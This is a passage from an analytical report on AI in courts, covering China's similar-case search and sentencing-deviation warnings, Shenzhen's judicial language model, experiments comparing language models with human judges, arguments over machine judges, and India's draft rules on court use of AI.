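A defendant without a lawyer has much less protection. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, while free American collections are incomplete and do not show whether a precedent is still good law. In their test, a direct lookup in CourtListener, the main free database they used, failed to find 132 genuine citations. Someone who relied on it could have mistaken real rulings for fakes. Canada offers a better model. A non-profit body there provides free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage of cases since 2001.

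People without legal training may also get worse answers from the same tool. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they tend to describe their problems in everyday words and may include a mistaken idea of the law in their questions, which a model can then accept. Das and colleagues found some support for this: questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer unsupported answers than those written from a citizen's, and false assumptions in a question often led to errors. A man in a cell who asks, "Which cases say they must release me after 48 hours?" may receive a list of cases even if no such rule exists.

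He may also have no internet access and only a few minutes before a judge. If the prosecutor cites a ruling against him, he is unlikely to know whether it is real, has been overruled or is described inaccurately. In such a hearing, the judge has to do the checking a defence lawyer would otherwise do, and should read every ruling the order relies on before signing it.

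## China's similar-case search: when research starts to steer the ruling

Legal research tools can mislead a judge by returning false rulings or missing relevant ones. In China, a search can also put pressure on a judge even when every ruling it finds is genuine. Chinese judges must look for similar earlier rulings in some cases, and many courts use software to search for them. Some of this software also predicts a sentence from past cases and warns when a judge's draft is too far from it.

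### When a judge must search

Chinese courts apply written codes, and earlier rulings generally do not bind them. Court rules once prohibited judges from citing past decisions. That changed after 2010, when the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, began selecting and editing a small number of "guiding cases" for other courts to follow. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025) reports that there were 229 by May 2024.

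In July 2020 the court issued guidance on a much larger group, "similar cases", which are final rulings that resemble the pending case in their facts, disputed points or legal issues. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a judge must search for them when there is a proposal to send the pending case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee, when the legal principles are unclear or not yet uniform, when the court president or a division head demands it, and in "other relevant circumstances". A routine theft case may need no search unless a superior asks for one.

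The judge works down a ranking of courts and may stop at the first level that produces a similar case.

| Order | Rulings to search | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases | The judge should follow them unless they conflict with newer law |
| 2 | Model cases and other rulings of the Supreme People's Court | The judge may consider them |
| 3 | Reference cases and rulings of the province's high court | The judge may consider them |
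| 4 | Rulings of the next court up and of the judge's own court | The judge may consider them |

The judge must record which database they searched, how they searched it and how they used the results. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), this record goes into the case file, either on its own or in the trial report, which the parties and their lawyers cannot see. If a party cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why, but the judge may respond to any other cited case less formally, for instance at the hearing. The guidance therefore requires judges to give few public reasons for departing from an ordinary similar case.

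In practice, judges often do not respond to the cases that parties cite. Xu studied more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned guiding cases or similar-case search. Courts did not respond to the citation in nearly two-thirds of the disputes about guiding cases, and they appeared to ignore the parties' requests or submissions in 85 per cent of the disputes about similar cases. Xu found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a decision because the judge failed to follow a guiding case. But appeal courts sometimes sent a case back because the judge had not searched, and one judge wrote that a ruling by the court directly above had "weak, latent binding force". Judges may also have followed similar cases without saying so, since the search results stay in internal files.

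Some judges used the search to investigate the parties rather than to research the law. In a dispute over a married couple's debts, a court relied on what the wife had said about their finances in two earlier cases, and it is unclear whether the creditor knew about them. Other courts counted a shopper's previous compensation claims to decide whether she was a genuine consumer. These were civil cases, but a criminal judge could do the same and find an old statement that the defendant has had no chance to answer.

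### From past sentences to a warning

A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software as early as 2006, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a guide to AI in the country's criminal justice system. With the simpler tools, a judge in a drunk-driving case selects facts such as the blood alcohol level and sees the average sentence in similar cases. Shanghai's "206" system, which the city's high court developed with the technology company iFlytek, checks evidence, learns from past cases and recommends sentences to prosecutors and judges.

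*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that the 206 system considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. The system also suggests whether to detain a suspect. Most Chinese criminal cases now involve leniency in return for a guilty plea. Prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence while negotiating, so the prediction can affect the outcome before a judge has seen the case.

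Jiangsu province's high court has a platform that compares the predicted sentence with the actual one and issues a warning if they differ by more than a fixed threshold. In the city of Yibin, each court chooses which kinds of case its system should flag, and the system alerts a higher court, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China’s Smart Court Systems*. A person then decides what to do about the alert. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) found through fieldwork and court documents that judges who depart from earlier rulings must first justify this to the court's leaders.

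An invented case shows how such a system could work. Zhao steals an electric scooter, confesses and pays the owner back. He has no criminal record. The judge wants to give him six months in prison because he looks after his disabled mother. The software finds 20 earlier thefts with a similar value, a confession and no record, and their average sentence is ten months. It issues a warning if a draft differs from the average by more than 30 per cent:

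deviation = |draft − average| / average = |6 − 10| / 10 = 40%

None of the 20 rulings binds the judge, and the law allows six months. But she must now justify six months in writing to her division head, while ten months would need no explanation. She could also avoid the warning by giving Zhao seven months, exactly 30 per cent below the average. He would spend an extra month in prison because of a software setting his lawyer may never hear about.

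The average depends on which facts the designers chose to match. Suppose eight of the 20 thieves had repaid the victim, as Zhao did.

| | Repayment ignored | Repayment matched |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases found | 20 | 8 |
| Average sentence | 10 months | 7 months |
| Range without a warning | 7 to 13 months | About 5 to 9 months |
| A draft of six months | 40% below average: warning | 14% below average: no warning |

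The designers made a decision about punishment when they left out repayment. The effect could also grow over time, because if the judge settles for seven months, later searches will find a seven-month sentence where she thought six was right. After many such cases, the database would contain few sentences outside the permitted range, and the norm would seem to have more support among judges than it had.

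Prosecutors in Beijing have a related duty under a 2023 rule of the city's procuratorate (北京市人民检察院, 2023). They must search for similar cases if a planned decision may conflict with a final decision that their own office or a higher one made in a similar case.

### The 2022 opinion: AI may not decide

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2022) published an opinion on AI in the courts. Article 5 prohibits AI from deciding in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges must make the decisions and bear final responsibility for them. Users may choose whether to accept AI assistance and may stop using it at any time.

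Article 5 also lets courts use AI output as a reference when they supervise and manage trials. Article 10 encourages deviation warnings and lists them under court management, alongside anti-corruption tools. A judge may therefore be free to ignore the sentencing tool, but her court president could still receive a warning about her draft ruling. The opinion requires AI systems to be explainable and testable for the bodies that review them, but it gives defendants no right to examine the systems.

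*AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report on AI in Shenzhen's courts by the business news outlet 第一财经, notes that Chinese rules make judges answerable for life for the quality of their cases. An American judge whose bail decision turns out badly may fear criticism, but a Chinese judge has a lasting professional reason to stay close to the average. If Zhao gets six months and steals again, the file will show that his judge dismissed a warning. If he gets a longer sentence, nobody will ask the engineer who left out repayment to explain the extra time.

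Wu and Lin found that the complexity of the 206 system also gives officials an excuse when a sentence is wrong, because they can blame the algorithm, its developer or whoever relied on it. Article 5 settles who is formally responsible, but it does not give the judge the information she would need to explain the prediction.

### Language models in the courts

Shenzhen's courts introduced a language model in June 2024, at first for civil and commercial cases, and it now also covers criminal and administrative ones. The model summarises the facts and points of dispute, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasons for a judgment. By June 2026 it had assisted with more than 600,000 cases. *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (百姓关注, 2026), a report from a Guizhou television channel, adds that 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing its functions by September and that a gradual national rollout would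 follow.

Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed about 20 Shenzhen judges and developers in 2024. He describes a fixed order of work in which the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. This order reduces one danger of the sentencing tools because the judge decides first, but the model's summary of the facts and points of dispute can still influence that decision. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw a recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, and they suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult AI.

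But the order creates another risk, which Liu Zhuang and other researchers call an "echo of bias". The model supplies well-organised arguments for whatever the judge has already decided. Suppose Zhao's judge is irritated by his manner in court and settles on 14 months. If she had to write the reasons herself, she might notice how weak they were and reconsider, but a fluent draft takes away that opportunity. Liu Zhuang says researchers have not yet confirmed this risk, and he thinks the system's benefits far outweigh its risks. He also argues that judges who lack an official tool will use commercial chatbots privately, with less protection for confidential files.

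He expects the order of work to last at least ten years, partly because he thinks models cannot judge the facts of a case. Models are improving too quickly to assume that, so the legal rule that judges bear responsibility is a firmer reason to expect the order to last. Some Chinese courts already depart from it. Luo describes experimental systems that draft a whole judgment, including the verdict, and judges in one Jiangsu court said their system offered "multiple-choice justice".

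The official position has changed little while the software has advanced. In its 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court again told courts to keep AI in an assisting role. The court issued its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, but it covers matters such as deepfakes and self-driving car accidents (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). The 2022 opinion still appears to be the main rule for judges' own use of AI.

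### Have sentences become more consistent?

Good studies of this are scarce. The most relevant figures come from Wu and Lin, who obtained data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23 per cent less time.

Wu and Lin do not mention random assignment in their summary of the study, so prosecutors may have used the software more often in simple cases, which are quicker and less likely to cause disagreement between a prosecutor and a judge. The 206 system also advises judges. If the prosecutor and the judge both see the same prediction, they will agree more often whether or not the predicted sentence is fair. Wu and Lin conclude that the system appears to make sentencing more consistent and to reduce arbitrary detention, but the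 acceptance rate cannot establish either.

Newsgd reports that Shenzhen's courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases in the three months after the model's launch, 31 per cent more than a year earlier. Without similar courts for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the model. The figures also exclude criminal cases, so they are not evidence of its effect on prison sentences.

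No published trial appears to have randomly given sentencing software to some Chinese judges and not others, as the American trials did with risk scores. Researchers could do something nearly as useful with the 23 pilot courts by measuring how much sentences for similar thefts varied before and after each court adopted the new functions, and comparing the change with courts that had not adopted them. They would also need to read the case files to find out why the variation changed. If sentences for thefts like Zhao's used to range from four to 16 months and now range from eight to 12, the judges may have stopped either acting arbitrarily or taking disabled mothers into account.

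People outside the courts would struggle to do this research because they cannot see many of the rulings. Courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and about 11 million in 2025, according to 第一财经. A newer national database is open only to court staff. A defence lawyer who wanted to repeat the search in Zhao's case might not find the same 20 theft cases.

### Protection for defendants or control over judges

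The argument for consistency is strong. Chinese criminal law often allows a wide range of sentences for the same offence, and differences between judges and regions have long damaged trust in the courts. The problem isn't unique to China, since the bail magistrates in Texas also reached different outcomes for similar defendants. A deviation warning could protect Zhao from the irritated judge, because 14 months is 40 per cent above the average. It could also expose a judge who had taken a bribe to be lenient. Asking a judge to explain an unusual sentence is reasonable, and appeal courts everywhere do it.

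Luo sees the same systems as a means of control. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person" to "algorithm-watching-person". Internal court authorities often decide which cases count as similar. This fits the aims of the 2020 guidance. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the main motive for similar-case search was arguably administrative consistency within the court system. Private companies also have influence. About 300 iFlytek staff worked on the 206 system, with advice from more than 400 officials. A Chinese law professor quoted by the journalist Stephen Chen warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

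Luo gives no figures for how often warnings change a sentence. Xu found that many Chinese judges ignored guiding cases, so we shouldn't assume that they obey every instruction about precedent. But a warning may be harder to ignore than a case that a defence lawyer cites, because the warning goes to the people who manage the judge's work.

On both readings, a judge should explain an unusual sentence, and the dispute is largely about who hears the explanation. In Zhao's case, the judge explains it to the division head, who did not hear the evidence, while Zhao learns nothing about the warning. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. They recommend giving the defence access to such tools. Zhao's lawyer could then point out that the search had ignored repayment, and the judge could give Zhao six months without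 having to defend the sentence as an exception.

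## Language models as judges: the experiments and the argument

In Shenzhen, the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the language model drafts reasons for it. A model could also read both sides' arguments, decide who wins and write the ruling itself. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested this with the appeal of a general facing 27 years in prison, a case that American judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored whether the general was likeable, which was roughly the opposite of what the judges had done.

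It is not obvious which of them judged better. Lawyers also disagree about whether a machine should decide such cases, no matter how well it judges.

### One appeal, two generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges a lightly altered appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting murder and other crimes by an armed group in Bosnia. He had sent the group ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was attacking civilians. Both sides agreed that he had not directed this help specifically at the crimes. The judges had to decide whether the law required such direction for a conviction. If it did, he had to be acquitted.

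Each judge worked alone for just under an hour with the briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier appeal ruling, then wrote a paragraph of reasons. The researchers randomly assigned each judge either *Vasiljević*, which favoured the defence by defining aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime, or *Šainović*, which rejected that requirement. Neither precedent was strong, because the definition in *Vasiljević* came up in passing and the man convicted in *Šainović* had been at the scene of crimes by his own army.

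The general's identity and character also varied. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the bloodshed and had joined a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, chaired a nationalist party and had said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's character affects whether sending the supplies was a crime.

The table shows how often the judges upheld the conviction, counted from the decisions in Spamann and Klöhn's online appendix.

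| | Precedent favours the defence | Precedent favours the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

Judges upheld Vuković's conviction more than twice as often as Horvat's, and the precedent made almost no difference. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision by mistake, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting those three decisions would narrow the gap between the two rates from 45 to 40 percentage points.

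The written reasons gave little hint of this. The judges discussed the statute, policy and precedent, and only one mentioned either man's attitude, dismissing Horvat's remorse. But they treated the same precedent differently depending on the defendant. All five who mentioned *Šainović* in Vuković's case followed it, compared with three of the six who mentioned it in Horvat's. The numbers are very small, but they fit the suspicion that some judges chose a result and then found the law to support it.

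A larger study found a much smaller effect. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the case to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the Americans. The gap between the generals was nine percentage points, which could just about be due to chance. Precedent moved decisions by five or six points, even when the judges outside the United States received a disguised version of the tribunal's real ruling on the same facts. The judges also had to propose a prison term, and a randomly assigned example of 10, 25 or 40 years in the instructions influenced their choices.

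### The model's turn

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the original American version of the experiment. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way in Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), which compared 91 students from elite American law schools with 31 federal judges. The judges responded to sympathy instead.

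Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else. Their blog summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the language model Claude drafted and they edited, suggests that this formalism is embedded in the model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts are weak evidence for that.

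Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a civil case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had asked 61 federal judges which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Some judges had to use a firm rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies, and others a flexible standard, under which the law of the state most closely connected to the case applies. The law had at best a weak influence on the judges' decisions. Sympathy had no detectable influence, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 45-point gap.

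GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models departed from the law, as the judges had, so not every language model is strictly formalist. Posner and Saran see a trend towards formalism as models improve, and ask whether it makes them better or worse judges than people.

### What following the law more closely proves

These experiments show that a model can take a short file, find the legal question and disregard legally irrelevant facts. This is a virtue, because Vuković, though unpleasant, was entitled to the same reading of the statute as Horvat. If a judge's dislike keeps an extra 45 people in every hundred in prison, the law is not protecting them.

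But a judge or a model can follow precedent too closely. *Vasiljević* contained a passing definition in a ruling about something else, and the judges who declined to follow it for that reason had a respectable legal argument. A judge who treated every such remark as decisive would misunderstand how precedent works. The car accident study counted any departure from the law as an "error", but Posner and Saran concede that a judge applying a flexible standard may just be using the discretion it gives. In their view, whether GPT-4o judged better or worse than the judges may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

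The model may also have had an advantage over the judges, who had never seen the case. The tribunal's rulings and the experiment were public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model's training data could have included the legal question and even the test.

The facts were also settled in advance, as they would not be at Martin's bail hearing in the invented burglary case. A model might be more reliable than a tired magistrate at applying a precedent that the lack of a fixed address isn't enough to jail him. But the court would still have to judge whether Martin's friend is telling the truth about the spare room and whether Martin will come back to court, which no precedent can establish. In the nearest test on bail, in Dane County, the language model Llama 3 would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioners did.

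*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The researchers concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

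The finding on consistency is useful, but the claim about accuracy is weaker. If five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, the average is 6 and the judges are 2.4 years away from it on average. A model that always gives 8 years is only 2 years away, so it counts as more accurate, even though it raises the average sentence by two years. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. An average also keeps any prejudice that most of the judges share.

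Consistency in an experiment also doesn't guarantee consistency in court. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, asked ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 wordings each, and the answers changed with the wording. In a real case, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer choose much of the wording, and whoever runs the system writes its instructions. A court would need to test its own model by changing the phrasing, the defendant's name and the order of the arguments, and checking that the punishment stays the same.

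### Two arguments for a machine judge

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a test for machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), before language models could write a competent ruling. Expert readers would compare opinions by a program and by human judges without knowing which were which. If they regularly preferred the program's opinions, and its operators could protect it from hacking, Volokh thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though it uses no human judgement to produce its opinions.

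He chose persuasion over correctness because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer, which leaves no agreed standard for marking. We already assess human judges largely by whether their opinions convince other lawyers. Models may be close to passing this test. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that models' opinions can be difficult to distinguish from human ones.

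Volokh's test works better for appeals on points of law than for bail. A good writer can produce equally persuasive opinions for keeping Martin in jail and for releasing him, and readers who see only one of them cannot tell whether the writer chose the right side. Unless they check the citations, they may also be persuaded by a precedent that does not exist. The test would therefore also need checks on the facts and citations, and evidence that the program reaches the same result when someone reruns the case.

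In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined whether people should have a right to have a human make the decisions that affect them. He considered whether human decisions are more accurate overall, whether they let people take part and receive reasons, whether they are better reasoned and more individualized, and whether machine decisions harm third parties. He found that none of these grounds supports a general right. He argued that an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually serve people better.

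In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones. For example, of the people to whom it gives a 20 per cent chance of missing court, about 20 per cent miss it. Huq uses the term more broadly, to cover discrimination, privacy and due process as well. A right to a tool calibrated in this broader sense would have helped Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of a moderate risk score. He could have demanded proof that the tool was sound and fit for that purpose, which a right to a human decision alone would not have entitled him to do.

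Huq correctly argues that a right to a human decision can have little value. In the mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten bail judges made worse predictions than the program they were overriding. But a well-calibrated tool might also rate Alexander a moderate risk, and he would then need someone who could hear about his clean disciplinary record and act on it. The two rights protect against different failures, so a person facing years in prison has reason to want both.

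### Do the reasons have to be the real ones?

Volokh and Huq both assess a machine mainly by its output. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, thinks the origin of the reasons matters too. As Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents his argument, a court's authority to bind people depends on a justification that is specific to the case and that a human judge has written and can defend. A program cannot supply that justification, however accurate it is on average, because its output rests on statistical correlations. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a similar point about a program that perfectly predicts what a good judge would do. The program would reach the right answer through patterns in legal texts, but the answer would not rest on the kind of rationale that a valid ruling needs.

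Human judges may not meet this standard either. The judges in Horvat's case wrote about the law, but Horvat's character seems to have influenced many of them. If a ruling were valid only when the written reasons were the real ones, some human rulings would be invalid, and we could seldom tell which. Under Volokh's test, sincerity matters little because readers assess the written argument. Appeal courts similarly ask whether the stated reasons support the decision and rarely investigate what the judge was thinking.

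A model's hidden influences may be easier to discover than a judge's. Researchers can give a model the same appeal thousands of times, changing only the defendant's nationality, without it remembering the earlier versions as a judge would. If the result changes with the nationality, they have found a prejudice that the model's written reasons would not reveal.

But such a test shows how the model generally behaves, while Martin wants to know why it refused him bail. If his lawyer asks, the model will write another plausible explanation, which may be no more connected to the original decision than the first. A judge might also rationalise, but she has committed herself to the reasons she gave. If she told Martin that missing two court dates was enough to detain him, and next week releases a banker who missed three, his lawyer can hold her to what she said.

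The reply does not refute this part of De Oliveira's argument, which also raises a problem for human judges who sign a machine's text. He would allow software that supports a decision but not software that replaces it, and he draws the line at whether a human wrote the reasoning. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement close to that line, in which a model helps to write the opinion while the judge controls the reasoning and remains responsible for the decision. A judge would seem to satisfy him if she rewrote the draft until she could defend each step aloud, but not if she only corrected the spelling before signing.

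### Someone to answer for the punishment

Another objection is that whoever orders a prison sentence should have to face the prisoner and answer for it, because prison is the worst thing that most states do to their own citizens. A program cannot be ashamed of a wrongful sentence or lose its job over one. At his lecture, Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

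A court could, however, answer for a machine as it already does for its staff. If a clerk types the wrong release date and a prisoner stays in jail an extra week, the court corrects the record and the state may have to pay compensation, even though no judge made the mistake. A legislature could apply the same principle to a model by requiring a named presiding judge to defend its rulings, letting human judges reverse them on appeal, and making the state compensate anyone the model unlawfully detained. Martin would then have a forum, a way to get a wrong ruling corrected, and consequences for the error, which is more than Louisiana gives Alexander.

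This reply refutes the claim that nobody could answer for a machine's ruling, but it works less well as a defense of letting the machine make the decision. Courts let clerks prepare and record sentences, but not choose them. When the presiding judge has to explain why the model refused Martin bail, she can either repeat the model's text or read his file and form her own view. If she repeats the text, she is in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she did not make. If she forms her own view, a person makes the decision anyway, and Martin has spent longer in jail waiting for it.

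It would also be difficult to keep a model independent. The state prosecutes criminal cases, so if a justice ministry chose the model, wrote its instructions and approved its updates, one of the parties would control the judge. Leaving those tasks to the supplier would be no better. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, warns that the owner of a secret commercial system could adjust it whenever he disliked its decisions. To be accountable for a model, a court would have to control it directly, and few courts have the staff to do that.

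### Mercy

Judges sometimes spare people the rules would allow them to punish, but Posner and Saran's formalist model might not. In their blog summary, they suggest that experienced judges depart from strict formalism because they know when following it would be unjust. Robert Buckland, a British politician and former part-time judge, recalls in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that England's most senior judge told new recruits not to lose sight of their humanity. Buckland thinks intuition, emotional intelligence and common sense are essential to a good judge.

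But whatever helped Horvat also hurt Vuković, who had done the same thing but had worse manners and a different nationality. The experiment cannot distinguish compassion from prejudice, and neither can a prisoner who gets the harsher result. In Virginia, judges were lenient towards young offenders, which many people would call mercy, but they also gave Black offenders longer sentences than others with the same score. Buckland mentions two American judges, one of whom granted 5 per cent of asylum claims by Colombians and the other 88 per cent.

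The finding that sympathy did not sway GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal is also limited evidence about mercy. The question there was whether the general was guilty, and the law gives remorse no weight in deciding guilt, though it often counts at sentencing. A model that ignores remorse when deciding guilt and considers it when choosing the sentence would be applying the law correctly. Legislators could list the circumstances that justify leniency, such as a dying parent or a long record of good conduct, and a model could look for them in every case, including those where the defendant is hard to like.

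A list will always leave something out, though. Zhao, the scooter thief in the invented Chinese case, cared for his disabled mother, and his judge could give that weight even if it wasn't on a form. A model could do so too if its instructions let it consider anything relevant, but then it would have the same discretion that makes human judges inconsistent. Some people also think that mercy has to come from someone who could have insisted on the punishment and chose not to. On that view, a model that cut Zhao's sentence would not be showing him mercy. Zhao would probably accept the reduction anyway, because the length of his sentence matters more to him than whether we call it mercy.

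### The weight on a juror

Sonali Chakravarti, a political theorist who studies juries, objects in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that fear of hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judging guilt. A program measures the amount of uncertainty, but jurors must also consider what kind it is. Two defendants might each seem 92 per cent likely to be guilty, with doubt remaining in one case because the only witness may be lying and in the other because nobody tested the blood on the knife. In the second case, a careful juror would want to know why nobody did the test.

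Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians afraid of making a judgement that belonged to God. He also thought requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people could share the responsibility. For Chakravarti, a verdict shows that members of the community are willing to bear the burden of punishing someone.

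A defender of machines can reply that a juror's unease does nothing for an innocent man who goes to prison anyway. It helps him only if it makes the jury more careful, and it might instead make jurors hurry to finish. A court could make a model careful by setting its threshold for conviction very high, or by requiring it to list what evidence is missing. A capable language model could notice, for example, that a knife was never tested.

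Bearing a burden is also different from being accountable. Juries in the United States normally give no reasons, and a defendant cannot summon a juror to explain the verdict. By Whitman's own account, the unanimity rule spreads responsibility so that no single juror carries all of it, much as responsibility gets lost among the engineers, officials and clerks behind a risk score. A jury is easier to defend as a check on the state that a model would not provide, because prosecutors must persuade twelve people whom the government doesn't employ.

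The argument covers only some decisions about liberty. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty, so he never faced a jury, and juries do not decide bail or parole. Judges and parole board members can feel the same weight jurors do, but someone who handles dozens of files a day may not feel it often.

### Judging as a human role

Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, believes that judging is "an inherently human business". In a June 2026 newspaper article, he accepted that AI can help judges get through huge volumes of documents, Scottish Legal News reports in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But he argued that logic is only part of the work, and that a judge needs to be able to empathise with people's hopes, failings and follies.

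This is plausible as a description, but as an argument against change it risks assuming its conclusion, since humans perform every role until a machine does. Buckland shares much of Sumption's view of judges but doubts that courts need a fully qualified judge for every case. He thinks a trained clerk or a sophisticated program could handle thousands of formulaic matters, and cites guilty pleas and simple traffic offences as cases that England already handles digitally. But a guilty plea can lead to prison, so his category would have to be narrower for decisions about liberty.

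A better version of Sumption's argument concerns equality. A judge lives under the law she applies. She could be arrested, her son could be refused bail, and she knows what a month away from her family would mean. When she jails Martin, she applies to another citizen a rule that also binds her. A model has nothing comparable at stake, and greater accuracy wouldn't change that. It is hard to say how much this should count. A defendant might reasonably give up some of this equality for a lower chance of being wrongly jailed, but a legislature that makes that exchange for everyone should at least understand what would be lost.

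Sumption also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision from a human more readily than one that seems to come from a machine. Researchers have begun to test a similar prediction.

### Do people think machine judges are fair?

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. People rated the human-led proceedings as fairer, all else being equal, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. They rated an AI-led proceeding with a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human-led proceeding with neither.

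The reasons behind the ratings are awkward for Sumption. People preferred human judges largely because they expected a more accurate and thorough decision, and less because of distinctively human qualities. If that is right, the preference could weaken as models improve and the public notices. The results also suggest that the public would dislike Louisiana's parole rule, because it uses a machine's rating and provides no hearing or explanation.

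In a 2025 study that Mystal describes, published in the journal Behavioral Sciences, participants compared a judge who set bail or a sentence using expertise alone with one who consulted AI. White, Black and Hispanic participants all preferred the judge who relied on expertise, but Black participants gave the judge who used AI higher fairness ratings than white and Hispanic participants did.

Mystal, who is Black and a fierce critic of American courts, understands the reaction but thinks it is a mistake, because he expects AI to reproduce the racism in the records it learns from. He calls human or AI judges a choice between evils. The experiments measure whether a procedure seems fair, so they cannot show whether he is right. A biased system with a friendly manner could score well. The participants were also rating other people's cases, and somebody who has just lost a bail hearing may feel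 differently about both kinds of judge.

A cautious trial would be one way to learn more. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests letting AI decide minor cases if all parties consent. Volokh saw private arbitration as a place to start, and the American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI platform for settling disputes. Two companies disputing an invoice can freely choose an AI arbitrator, and either can absorb the loss.

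Consent means less when the person giving it is in a cell. Martin may choose a model's ruling tonight over a judge's on Monday only because he wants to go home. A court could protect him by letting the model order release but never detention, and by sending every refusal to a judge who must hear him and decide afresh. The judge should not see the model's answer first, because it might make her hesitate to release him. Someone would still have to answer to the victim if Martin broke into another house that weekend, and the court should name that person before the trial starts.

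## India and the European Union: two legal limits on AI in court

India's Supreme Court and the European Union have both drawn up rules that keep human judges in charge when courts use AI, but they treat risk scores differently. India's draft rules let judges use AI to find precedents but forbid any AI score that predicts how an accused person will behave. EU law bans some predictions of crime and otherwise allows both precedent searches and risk scores under conditions, most of which take effect in December 2027.

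### A draft for every court in India

A committee of three Indian Supreme Court judges published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* on 3 June. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), a notice issued with the full text, gave the public until 15 July to respond. The rules would cover the Supreme Court, the High Courts, and every court and tribunal below them.

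The rules do not appear to be in force. The Chief Justice of India has to bring them into effect for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice has to do so for the courts in its territory, so they could apply in one state but not in a neighbouring one. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still called them a draft on 24 November 2026.

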